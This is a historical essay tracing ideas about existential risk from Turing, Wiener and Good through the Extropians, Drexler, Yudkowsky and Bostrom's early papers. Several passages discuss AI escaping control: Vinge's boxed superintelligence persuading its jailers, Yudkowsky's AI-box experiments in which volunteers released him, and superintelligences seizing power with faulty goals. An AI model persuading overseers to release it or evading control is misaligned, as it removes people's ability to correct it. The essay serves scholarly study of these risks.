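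Turing seems to have worried more about humiliation than about death. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another of his 1951 remarks, that even if we could keep machines in their place by turning off the power "at strategic moments", we should feel greatly humbled as a species. Turing didn't explain why a machine that could outthink us would let us turn it off.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave a more practical warning in the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He pointed out that people can control a machine only if they understand what it is doing in time to intervene. A driver who reacts too slowly may hit the wall before he can brake. Machines may work so fast that we understand a decision only after they have carried it out, when it is too late for our criticism to matter.

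Wiener also saw that a machine could do harm by doing exactly what people had asked. He imagined a computer that plays war games by rules that don't match what a country wants. It might win on points while sacrificing everything the country cared about, including its own survival. He compared this with the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop.

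Arthur Samuel, whose draughts program had learned to play better than he did, published a refutation in the same journal that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will of its own, and produces nothing that people haven't put into it, unless it malfunctions. But the computer in Wiener's example doesn't need a will to be dangerous, because people gave it the wrong rules for its war game.

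Few people seem to have built on Wiener's warning. A LessWrong post, *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, points out that parts of his paper closely match the site's discussions of AI risk, and its writer sounds surprised by the overlap. That suggests at least one Rationalist came across Wiener after learning the same ideas elsewhere.

### Good's intelligence explosion

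According to a timeline by Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, I. J. Good had his main idea by 1959, that a machine able to design a better machine would set off an "explosion" (Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Good wrote that year that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought it important to give such machines the aim of serving people.

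Three years later, Good (1962) described a possible route in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He expected the hardest step to be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. From there, engineers could reach the level of a human baby at many times the cost, and that of the baby Newton for only a little more. They could then educate the machine, teach it about its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

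In 1965, I. J. Good published the version of the argument that people now quote, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (which some catalogues date to 1966).

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
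4. Those machines could design better ones again, which would produce an intelligence explosion and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, as long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The third step is less obvious than it looks, because a machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design anything better than itself. Good can answer that people designed the first machine, so a better designer should be able to improve on their work. But his definition compares the machine with individuals, whereas large teams build computers, using factories and decades of accumulated experience. A machine could outdo every engineer on a team and still fall short of what they achieved together.

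The fourth step holds only if the improvements keep coming. Each new machine is a better designer, but it also faces a harder problem, because its predecessors have already found the easy improvements. Yudkowsky's ratio *k* measures this, and Good's premises don't fix its value. The word "explosion" also implies speed, but better design alone won't make the process fast if each new machine must wait for a factory to build it or for an experiment to finish.

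Good had considered some of these doubts in 1962. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. If it did, the hope of an explosion in science would rest on specially bred human geniuses. He also noticed that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement. His solution was to let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger, but he didn't explain why anyone should want a selfish machine to become more powerful.

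The condition at the end of Good's argument, that humans can keep the machine under control, matters most for human survival. It is easy to leave out because the earlier steps make sense without it, and Good gave it only half a sentence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a 1993 essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge objected that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

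Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and he listed physical extinction among the possible results. He thought competition would keep the work going even if every government feared it. He also doubted that locking the machine up would help. He asked readers to imagine being prisoners who think a million times faster than their jailers. Over some years of their own time, he argued, such prisoners could surely come up with helpful advice that would also set them free.

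Good came to agree with him. Good's 1965 paper had opened with the claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that in 1998 Good wrote about himself in the third person and said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

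### Moravec's welcome

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed that machines would replace us, but he accepted it. In *Mind Children* (1988) he wrote that intelligent machines threaten our existence, since even those no cleverer than people would have enormous advantages in competing with us. Yet he thought we had very little choice but to rush to build them if our culture was to remain viable. He argued that a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun would sooner or later destroy a culture that stood still, while a larger and more capable one could spread and might survive for ever.

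Moravec could accept the end of humanity because he cared about the survival of the culture and regarded the machines as its heirs, as the title of his book suggests. As with Stapledon's later human species, replacement by machines need not be an existential catastrophe, depending on what the machines were like. Machines that remembered us and had lives worth living would be very different from machines that only copied themselves, and Moravec had little reason to be confident that we would get the first kind.

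Moravec's argument from natural disasters has a timing problem. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs struck 66 million years ago, and the sun will take billions of years to expand, but he expected the machines within decades. If they threaten our existence, a delay of a thousand years would add almost nothing to the danger from asteroids and would give people time to make the machines safer. An engineered virus is a better example for him, because it might come as soon as the machines.

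### Dangers taken one at a time

Most of these writers dealt with a single danger. Russell and Einstein wrote about bombs, Sagan about smoke and Wiener about automation. In *Silent Spring* (1962), which Beard and Bronson quote, Rachel Carson called chemical contamination the central problem of the age "along with" extinction by nuclear war. But she was writing about pesticides, and she did not try to work out which of the two was the greater threat to humanity.

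Good and Moravec most needed to compare risks, because both thought humanity needed intelligent machines to survive and so were recommending one danger as protection against others. Neither addressed in any detail the questions needed to judge whether this was wise: how likely the machines were to destroy us, how far they would reduce the other risks, and whether a world without people but full of thinking machines would be a loss.

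Two authors did put the dangers side by side. Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979) sorts them into five classes, from the end of the universe down to the collapse of a civilisation whose people survive. Leslie's book covers war, disease, asteroids, physics experiments, intelligent machines and philosophies that might persuade people to welcome extinction. Leslie treated all these dangers as possible causes of one outcome, extinction, and gave an overall probability for it.

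Leslie's risks were all ways humanity could go extinct, and Asimov's classes each describe some kind of destruction, so a permanent tyranny would not fit into either book. Neither man set up an institute where others could continue the work.

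## How did transhumanist mailing lists lead to the study of risk?

In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for nanotechnology, by which Drexler meant machines that build things atom by atom. He thought such machines might cure most diseases but might also destroy life on Earth. In the 1990s many people who shared his expectations met on the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group whose members included Hanson, Yudkowsky and Bostrom. They hoped to live for centuries, and few seem to have joined out of fear. Some came to study extinction because the technologies they were counting on looked powerful enough to cause it.

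### Who was on the Extropians list

Until the late 1980s, people who hoped for cryonics, space colonies or longer lives mostly belonged to separate groups. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) describes the Extropians as a catalyst that brought these groups together. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. "Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down.

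In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) told newer subscribers to the list which attitudes its members shared. His principles included "boundless expansion" and "dynamic optimism". Hanson (1996) replied the next day, wondering how many members held those principles. He guessed that members mainly shared technical knowledge, excitement about the future and a willingness to think carefully about it. If Hanson was right, a pessimist who took future technologies seriously could feel at home on the list.

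The early years of the list are hard to reconstruct because the public archive begins in about July 1996. Historians must rely on memories and on print sources such as *The Tomorrow People* (1995), an article in the newspaper The Observer that puts Hanson first among the magazine's thinkers. In *Re: Nextropians*, a thread from June 1999, another subscriber told Yudkowsky that the list had once been for paying members only and that nobody had archived the early posts. Yudkowsky compared this to the burning of the library of Alexandria. Some posts may survive in private hands, because Hanson (1996) had suggested in *Old Extropians Archives* that members pool their own copies.

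*The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), a book about people who work on catastrophic risks, says that Yudkowsky often corresponded with Bostrom. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a double feature on the extropians*, names Drexler among the prominent members. Its writer read through the archive and was surprised by how much of today's debate about AI and existential risk was already there in 1996.

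| Person | Evidence of taking part | Later work on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hanson | In *Extropy* by March 1995; on the list by July 1996 | Starts Overcoming Bias with Yudkowsky in 2006 |
| Anders Sandberg | A regular in the mid-1990s, as Bostrom remembers it | Joins FHI in January 2006 |
| Nick Bostrom | On the list by 1996, when he sent an email that caused a scandal decades later | Publishes "Existential Risks" in 2002; founds FHI in 2005 |
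| Eliezer Yudkowsky | On the list by November 1996 | Co-founds the Singularity Institute in 2000 |
| Eric Drexler | One of seven Extropians whose forecasts from 1995 survive | Works at FHI until it closes in 2024 |

In 1996, members of the mailing lists discussed Hanson's **Great Filter**. There are an enormous number of stars, yet we see no sign that anyone has colonised them. Some step between dead matter and a civilisation that spreads through space must therefore be very unlikely. If we have already passed that step, which might be the origin of life, we have been lucky. If it is still to come, we will probably die out before we spread.

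Others on the list suggested that advanced beings might not want to travel. Hanson answered in *Re: The Great Filter* that the more minds vary, the more likely it is that some will try. In *Re: Darwinian extropy* he added that even if only one star system in ten had beings who wanted to explore, that would still leave a factor of 10²⁰ to explain. Hanson had found a reason to fear extinction that didn't depend on any particular weapon.

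Hanson was much less impressed by the Singularity. In a September 1998 debate on the list, part of it with Vinge himself (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he asked why superhuman machines should bring very fast growth. He argued that progress had sped up for most of the last hundred thousand years without human brains becoming faster, and that computers had become enormously faster in the last century without much effect on growth. Hal Finney, a programmer, replied that computers might need to pass some threshold first, and that within a few decades their total power would exceed that of all human brains. Hanson said that even this might only mean an economy that doubled every two years, compared with about every fifteen at the time, and he wasn't sure that would be fast enough for Vinge.

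Vinge thought a very sudden takeoff was the most likely outcome, though he said it would be foolish to bet on it. Hanson gave up, complaining that Vinge wouldn't defend his dramatic opinions about speed. The speed of takeoff matters a great deal for risk because people have more chance to notice and correct mistakes if machines improve slowly. Hanson and Yudkowsky were still arguing about it ten years later.

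Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. The Extropians leaned libertarian, but Bostrom and Pearce wanted to include people of all political views and to free transhumanism from what critics called its "cultishness". Pearce's aim was to use technology to abolish suffering in people and animals. Bostrom wrote the association's FAQ with help from Pearce, More, Sandberg and others, and more than fifty people commented on drafts. In an early version of the association's declaration, written before Bostrom's paper on extinction, the members wrote that it would be tragic if technophobia kept people from the benefits of technology, and also tragic if a disaster or war involving advanced technology ended intelligent life.

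### Drexler's replicators

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) describes **assemblers**, molecular machines that put atoms where a program directs. A single assembler would take far too long to build anything large, so Drexler proposed that assemblers first copy themselves. In his example, each machine copies itself every 1,000 seconds, so their number doubles 36 times in ten hours, reaching about 68 billion (2³⁶). He calculated that they would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two, if they didn't run out of raw materials long before.

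Fast copying would make assemblers cheap, but also very hard to stop if they could run outdoors on ordinary matter, a scenario that became known as grey goo. Destruction also looks easier than repair. A machine that heals a damaged heart needs a way to recognise many kinds of cell and a plan of how they fit together, while one that wrecks the biosphere only has to consume matter and copy itself. Unlike someone who thinks assemblers are impossible, anyone who expects them to reverse ageing has to explain why nobody will ever build the destructive kind, by malice or mistake.

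Drexler wanted to develop nanotechnology carefully and build defences against dangerous replicators. He didn't want to stop the research, because he expected others to continue it. In 2000 the Foresight Institute published guidelines against building artificial replicators that could reproduce in an uncontrolled natural environment. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that factories would not need such machines, so a runaway accident was unlikely, although someone might still make them as weapons.

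Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, doubted that assemblers could exist. He argued that mechanical fingers made of atoms would be too thick to handle single atoms and would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes in living cells already hold molecules in position while they react. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that no published critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning. But nobody has built an assembler in the forty years since Drexler's book, so the danger that first led many transhumanists to think about extinction may not be real.

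### Bill Joy and relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and found it reassuring. In 1999 he learned that electronics built from single molecules would soon be practical, and he went back to the book. He was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long discussion of dangers.

In April 2000 Bill Joy published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine. He worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because all three might produce things that copy themselves and so, unlike a bomb that goes off once, could multiply. He also feared that small groups or even individuals could one day use these technologies with little more than knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories. He quoted John Leslie's estimate of the risk of extinction.

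Joy proposed **relinquishment**, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for some kinds of knowledge. He cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, thought relinquishment on such a scale would require a totalitarian government and drive the work underground. He accepted narrower limits, like Foresight's ban on replicators that could survive in nature. Max More objected that a ban would leave people to die of diseases that the technologies might have cured.

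Joy and his transhumanist critics agreed about how powerful the technologies might be but disagreed about whether everyone could be made to stop. A ban that stops only careful people makes things worse, because careless people will develop the technologies first, but even a long delay might be justified if the ban stops nearly everyone. The ban on biological weapons is a less encouraging precedent than Joy suggested, because the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing the treaty.

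Joy was not a transhumanist, but he got much of his material from people transhumanists admired. This is fairly good evidence that the same beliefs could lead to fear as well as hope. It doesn't show that they had to lead to fear, since More shared many of them and reached the opposite conclusion.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In November 1996, when he was seventeen, Yudkowsky announced an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" to the Extropians. He summarised its advice as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Sites*). Ten days later he wrote to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine, saying that nanotechnology was "just the beginning" compared with ways of enhancing intelligence (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Nanotechnology*). He complained that several Extropians had talked about contacting this person but none had done so.

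Eliezer Yudkowsky thought superintelligence would be good, so he wasn't afraid of it. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of a series of autobiographical posts from 2008, he describes this as an embarrassing error.

1. Either some things are truly valuable or nothing is.
2. If some things are, a superintelligence will discover what they are and act on them.
3. If nothing is, it doesn't matter whether a superintelligence kills everyone.
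4. In either case, people should build one as soon as they can.

The second step assumes that a machine that knows what is good will want to do it. But a machine could understand perfectly what people mean by "good" and have no interest in doing it, just as an atheist can understand a religion without obeying its rules. The problem with the third step is that even if the universe contains no values of its own, people care whether they and their children live, and that seems a good enough reason not to kill them.

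By September 1998, when Yudkowsky described his discovery of Vinge to the list, he had lost some of this confidence. He was still sure that superintelligent beings would be ethical, but he thought they might take us apart "for spare atoms" simply because it was efficient.

A year later, in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) defined failure as any event that sterilises Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System. He thought nanotechnology was the most likely cause, so he wanted programmers around the world to build a self-improving AI before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology. His target date was 2010, though he preferred 2005. Yudkowsky was therefore trying to prevent human extinction before he had much fear of AI, and that goal made him want AI sooner.

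A made-up example shows how much this plan depended on the AI being safe. Suppose that spending ten more years on AI means a 20 per cent chance that nanotechnology kills everyone first. If any AI would be safe, hurrying avoids that risk. But suppose that a hurried AI has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone and a careful one has a 10 per cent chance. The risk of extinction is then 50 per cent with hurrying and 28 per cent with waiting (the 20 per cent from nanotechnology plus a tenth of the remaining 80). Nanotechnology is as dangerous as before, but it no longer justifies hurrying.

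Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Atkins) founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Timelines wiki. The institute moved from the Atlanta area to California in February 2005, which may be why Beard and Torres date its founding to that year. In its early tax returns, the institute said its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The first return would normally have been due in 2001, so the word "Friendly" doesn't prove that Yudkowsky already feared AI when he co-founded the institute, and *The Plan to Singularity* suggests that he mainly wanted to build AI.

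He also started a mailing list, SL4, in February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of his scale for how startling people find ideas about the future. Subscribers discussed superintelligence and existential risks, and had to explain the basics less than on the Extropians' list.

In 2001 Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long technical document on how to give an AI good goals. He no longer assumed that an intelligent AI would develop good goals on its own, so its designers would have to supply them. One failure he describes is a "subgoal stomp", in which a subgoal displaces the goal it was supposed to serve. An AI that gathered computers in order to cure a disease might end up gathering them for their own sake, even if nobody had given it a malicious purpose.

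He remembers changing his mind gradually, rather than with that document. According to a summary of *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, another of the 2008 posts, he first allowed himself to think about Friendly AI as a contingency plan. This gave him a line of retreat from his old views and let him gradually raise his estimate of the chance that he had been wrong. He gave up on developing the AI in the open, but still meant to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money. He also kept repeating the usual arguments against relinquishment.

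In 2002 Yudkowsky tested an objection he often heard, that a dangerous AI could simply be kept locked in a computer. He played the AI and could only type messages, while a volunteer decided whether to release it. He ran the experiment twice that year, and both volunteers let him out. The second was David McFadzean, who had run the Extropians' mailing list. This is weak evidence about real machines, because there were only two volunteers and Yudkowsky has never published what he typed. It does show that an intelligent person who expects to resist persuasion may fail.

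In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates his real change to late 2002, when he understood that he could do everything he was supposed to do and "Nature was still allowed to kill you". He realized that good intentions and a clever argument would not save anyone if the AI was wrong. He also saw that for six years he had changed his opinions without really changing his plans, and that he had to admit he didn't yet know how to build a safe AI.

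In a comment on that post, the AI researcher Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected that this was also risky. He argued that anyone who tried to solve safety without a concrete design would probably miss something important. He also thought the work would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a careful group was unlikely to finish first. Yudkowsky answered that one couldn't add a good goal to an AI later, and that he couldn't see the problem clearly while watching his rivals. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, said that finishing first is worthless if the resulting machine kills everyone. Nesov is right, but this doesn't answer Legg's objection, because a group that finishes second may have no influence over what happens.

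These memories come from one man, writing six or more years later in a series of posts about admitting mistakes. He writes as if his younger self saw no danger in superintelligence, but in 1998 he told the Extropians that it might kill every human being. His views probably changed less than he suggests. Still, the archived posts confirm the main change, from wanting any superintelligence quickly to wanting only a safe one.

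It also gave him a new reason to care about how people think. In April 2003 he told SL4 that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers". Timelines records that he hoped to attract them with a book about rationality.

### Transhumanists who objected

More didn't follow Yudkowsky and Bostrom towards caution. In 2004 he proposed the **proactionary principle** in reply to the precautionary principle, whose strong forms would hold back a technology until someone shows it is safe. He thought people's freedom to innovate was too valuable for that. He wanted anyone who proposed a restriction to consider its drawbacks, including the benefits people would lose, and to keep it in proportion to the technology's likely harm.

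This works well for most technologies. Early aircraft killed many people, and engineers used the crashes to make later ones safer. A strong precautionary rule in 1905 might have prevented those deaths, but it might also have stopped aircraft from being developed. But nobody can learn from a disaster that leaves no survivors, as Bostrom had pointed out in his 2002 paper. More's principle allows strict limits in such cases, since he asks people to consider the size of the harm as well as its probability. Anyone who applies it still has to estimate the chance of something that has never happened.

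The sociologist Steve Fuller went further, calling Bostrom's conception of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Bostrom had co-founded. He complained that Bostrom treated risk as a threat when a transhumanist should see an opportunity. Fuller's model was Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist who had thought about how people might make use of the world after an atomic war. Fuller argued that planning for catastrophe produces useful inventions, such as the internet, even if the catastrophe never comes.

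Fuller's argument is about disasters that some people survive, which he considers much more likely than total annihilation. He may be right, but most survivable disasters are not what Bostrom means by existential risks. Fuller also says the Cold War succeeded on its own terms because none of the worst scenarios came true. That is poor evidence that the risk was worth taking, because if the very worst scenario had come true, nobody would have been able to write the essay.

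Fuller's better objection is about who "we" are. Bostrom's story of a superintelligence that destroys humanity sharply separates people from machines, and Fuller asks where the cyborgs are. If people gradually merge with their machines, *Homo sapiens* might disappear without anyone dying as a result. Bostrom's definition already allows for this, as it does for Stapledon's later human species. Bostrom also counted a permanent failure to become posthuman as a catastrophe, so it is hard to call his idea of risk un-transhumanist.

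## How did Nick Bostrom make it an academic subject?

After speaking at the Foresight Institute's gathering in April 2001, Bostrom sent the institute a longer version of his talk on existential risks. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a note on the institute's website, he asked for comments and wondered whether the text might become one of its white papers. It came out instead in March 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which had started in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Anonymous referees reviewed it first, but referees for that journal were unlikely to ask why humanity's potential should consist in becoming posthuman.

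Bostrom had reasons to want a wider audience. He later conceded to Sophie McBain (2014) of the *New Statesman* that the transhumanists he had met through mailing lists were "mainly crackpots", and said that serious researchers might avoid the field for fear of being associated with them. Within six years of the paper, he had written about the subject in a mainstream philosophy journal, founded an institute at Oxford and co-edited a book for Oxford University Press.

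### Four ways to lose the future

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom sorted dangers into a grid by scope and severity, with one box for those that are both global and terminal. He divided the dangers in that box into four classes, according to what happens to humanity's potential.

| Class | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | A terrorist releases an engineered virus that spreads for a long time before it kills |
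| Crunch | People survive but can never become posthuman | Civilisation collapses, and the survivors can't rebuild it because the easily mined coal, oil and ores are gone |
| Shriek | Some kind of posthumanity arrives, but it is a tiny part of what would have been desirable | One person's mind, copied into a computer, makes itself superintelligent and stops anyone else from following |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything worth having | Competition eliminates minds that spend time on anything unproductive |

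In the whimper scenario, minds that run on computers could copy themselves almost instantly, so they might evolve much faster than people do. Suppose two populations start out equal. One puts everything it earns into growth and expands by 10 per cent a year, while the other spends a little on music and friendship and expands by 9 per cent. After a thousand years, the first will be about 9,000 times as large as the second. Bostrom worried that the fastest-growing minds might not even be conscious. Taxing them could protect the slower-growing ones, but a society that refused to impose the tax would outgrow those that did.

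The names of the classes come from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", as Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods point out in *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*. They complain that Bostrom's lists read like a government briefing and present his assumptions without argument. The complaint is fair for crunches, some of which are disasters only by his definition. Bostrom thought crunches were much less likely than bangs and shouldn't dominate people's thinking.

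Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He called this a subjective opinion and based it on the separate dangers and on indirect arguments such as Hanson's Great Filter, but not on the doomsday argument, which he thought people were wrong to apply to our own case. He gave no calculation or deadline for the estimate, so it is hard to check. He added that even a 1 per cent risk would deserve very serious attention, and much of the paper would still hold if his estimate were far too high.

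### Where AI ranked

Bostrom listed the bangs in rough order of probability, as a basis for discussion. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and nuclear war second. The possibility that we live in a computer simulation and someone switches it off came third. He had argued that future civilisations might run enormous numbers of detailed simulations of their ancestors, in which case most minds like ours would be simulated. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth. Natural disease came ninth, asteroids tenth and runaway global warming last.

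In Bostrom's example of a badly programmed superintelligence, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked in the process. This resembles the "subgoal stomp" that Yudkowsky had described in 2001, except that here the designers confuse the means with the end.

AI mattered more to the argument than its fourth place suggests, because it also appears among the shrieks. In one, a superintelligence with faulty goals takes over and carries them out. In another, an uploaded mind improves itself. In a third, a repressive world government takes power, possibly because a small group controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. Machines far cleverer than people could therefore cause every specific shriek on the list, and Bostrom thought that shrieks as a group had substantial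 probability.

Three of the top four bangs were subjects that transhumanists discussed but few other people took seriously. There was much better evidence for the fifth, an engineered virus. Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive for mice had accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones, and they had published their work openly. Nobody had built a superintelligence or a self-copying nanomachine. Bostrom's order therefore rested mostly on argument, though it could still have been right, since a danger can be large before anyone has an example of it.

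Bostrom also wanted superintelligence to come early. He reasoned that we would have to face its dangers eventually, and that a superintelligence could help with the other risks. For instance, it could shorten the period between the first destructive nanomachines and a working defence against them. He thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, unless uploading turned out to be the better route to superintelligence, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

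This argument has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's 1999 plan. Even if people must face the dangers eventually, they may be able to reduce them by waiting.

### Why trial and error fails

Bostrom argued that nobody can deal with existential risks by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it, as engineers did with aircraft crashes. He thought societies would have to look for new threats in advance and pay for prevention before they had proof.

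This applies even when people survive. The subjects of a permanent world tyranny might understand which mistake led to it, but by definition they could never undo it.

The argument has limits, because people can learn from smaller failures of the same kind. The mousepox experiment was an error that killed only mice. The Cuban missile crisis frightened Washington and Moscow into setting up a direct line between them. Trial and error fails completely only when the first serious failure leaves no chance to try again, and how likely that is depends on the technology. It seems most likely with a machine that quickly goes from harmless to overwhelmingly powerful.

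Bostrom gave other reasons why ordinary institutions cope badly. Protection against these risks is a global public good, which means everybody benefits from it whether or not they pay. Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the world. A country with 4 per cent of the world's people gets only $4 billion of that, so it loses $6 billion if it pays alone. Each country therefore has a reason to wait for the others. Most of the people who would benefit may not have been born yet, and they can't contribute.

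### Maxipok

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb for setting priorities, called **maxipok**: maximize the probability of an okay outcome, meaning one that avoids existential disaster. Suppose one policy has a 10 per cent risk of existential disaster and otherwise leads to great prosperity, while another has a 9 per cent risk and otherwise leads to a poorer but acceptable world. Maxipok favours the second.

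He contrasted it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Maximin is useless here because we can't reduce the risk to zero. A collapse of the vacuum might have started in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and be on its way to us at the speed of light. The worst case of every action is therefore extinction, so maximin would favor whatever we'd enjoy most in the time we had left.

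Maxipok is flawed as a strict rule because it treats all okay outcomes as equal. A war that killed a billion people would count as an okay outcome if humanity eventually recovered, so someone who followed the rule strictly would accept such a war in exchange for a tiny reduction in existential risk. But Bostrom called maxipok a prima facie suggestion and said that there were clearly other moral aims.

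Still, some of the paper's recommendations are drastic. Bostrom imagined that a laboratory had just built a general-purpose assembler, that designs for destructive replicators were already on the internet, and that one country refused to accept controls. If persuasion failed, he argued, other countries would have to use force, even if that country had not attacked anyone. He stipulated that failure to act would very probably end in catastrophe. Real governments would have to judge that risk, often with poor information, and a government that wanted a war for other reasons could easily persuade itself that catastrophe was likely.

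He also saw a provisional case for developing surveillance technology as vigorously as possible, because it would help enforce rules. Elsewhere in the same paper, he wrote that advanced surveillance might allow a misguided world government to put down every rebellion and halt progress permanently. He did not weigh the existential risk that surveillance would lower against the one it would raise.

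Bostrom thanked Bill Joy, among others, for discussions, but he rejected a general retreat from technology in the paper. He counted a permanent failure to become posthuman as a disaster, so giving up technology would guarantee one. He preferred what he called **differential technological development**, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons. This is one of the paper's more useful ideas, because people can accept it without caring about posthumanity.

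### The arithmetic of *Astronomical Waste*

A year later, Bostrom made his case in *Utilitas*, an academic journal of utilitarian ethics. In *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom (2003) asked how much humanity loses by being slow to settle other star systems. The answer depends on how many people could live there, and Beard and Torres give his figures. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, may contain 10¹³ stars. If the region around each star could support 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could live there at once. If each person lived for about a century, delay would lose 10²³ lives per century, or roughly 30 trillion per second.

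The number is far larger if minds can run on computers. Bostrom assumed that a civilisation could get 10⁴² operations per second out of each star, and that a human mind needs about 10¹⁷. Each star could then run 10²⁵ minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸.

Bostrom concluded from this that preventing an existential catastrophe matters more than getting into space quickly, even though the argument seems to favor speed. A delay would only postpone the settlement of the stars, whereas a catastrophe would prevent it.

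1. Suppose the stars remain usable for a billion years, which is a cautious figure.
2. Suppose humanity has a 75 per cent chance of surviving to settle them, as it would if the risk were at Bostrom's minimum of 25 per cent.
3. The expected future is then 75 per cent of a billion years, or 750 million years.
4. A safer policy raises the chance to 76 per cent. The expected future is now 760 million years, less whatever the policy costs in delay.
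5. The safer policy is still better after a delay of 13 million years, because 76 per cent of 987 million is just over 750 million.

Whatever the starting risk, cutting it by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least ten million years (1 per cent of a billion). The number of people per star doesn't affect this result, because it multiplies the benefit of lower risk and the loss from delay equally. A reader who thinks 10³⁸ is absurd can therefore still accept the conclusion about speed and safety. The huge numbers matter when someone compares existential risk with other causes, such as curing malaria, because then only one side includes those future lives.

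The arithmetic assumes that the danger is mostly temporary. If humanity faces a 10 per cent risk of extinction in every future century, it can expect to last only about nine more centuries. Cutting this century's risk to 9 per cent adds about ten years to that, which wouldn't justify a long delay. Bostrom's conclusion holds only if the risk becomes very low once people have spread into space. That is plausible for asteroids and plagues, which strike one planet at a time, but less plausible for a hostile superintelligence that could follow people to other stars.

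It also assumes that creating happy people is good in itself. Many people deny this, as Narveson did, and see no waste in stars that nobody lives around. In his paper's abstract, Bostrom distinguishes standard utilitarians from "person-affecting" ones, who count only effects on people who will exist anyway, and concludes that the second group should accept a modified version of his view.

The modification is large. About 6.3 billion people were alive in 2003, and about 55 million were dying each year. If everyone alive then could live for thousands of years in a successful future, as many transhumanists hoped, cutting the risk by one percentage point would save an expected 63 million of them. Each year of delay would mean 55 million deaths. A cut of one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of little more than one year.

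Bostrom had noticed something similar in 2002. If we judge the future by what it offers people alive now, he wrote, even a smooth transition to posthumanity would count as a major existential risk if it took eighty years. (He left the question open.)

So Bostrom's reply only partly succeeds. It shows that a person who cares nothing for future generations still has a strong reason to prevent extinction, since 63 million expected lives is a large number, but it gives that person little reason to be patient. Bostrom also says that some mixed views, which add other moral considerations to utilitarian ones, lead to a similar conclusion. That seems right for any view that lets the number of future lives count without limit, but a view that caps how much they can count may lead to a different conclusion.

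### James Martin's money

Bostrom had returned from Yale to Britain with a postdoctoral fellowship and planned to combine his research on risk with a job teaching philosophy. Then James Martin decided to give Oxford a very large sum. Martin had studied physics there in the 1950s and made a fortune in computing. He thought university researchers had become too specialized. When Oxford announced the gift, Martin told The Independent that mankind faced problems that "could threaten the future of humanity itself".

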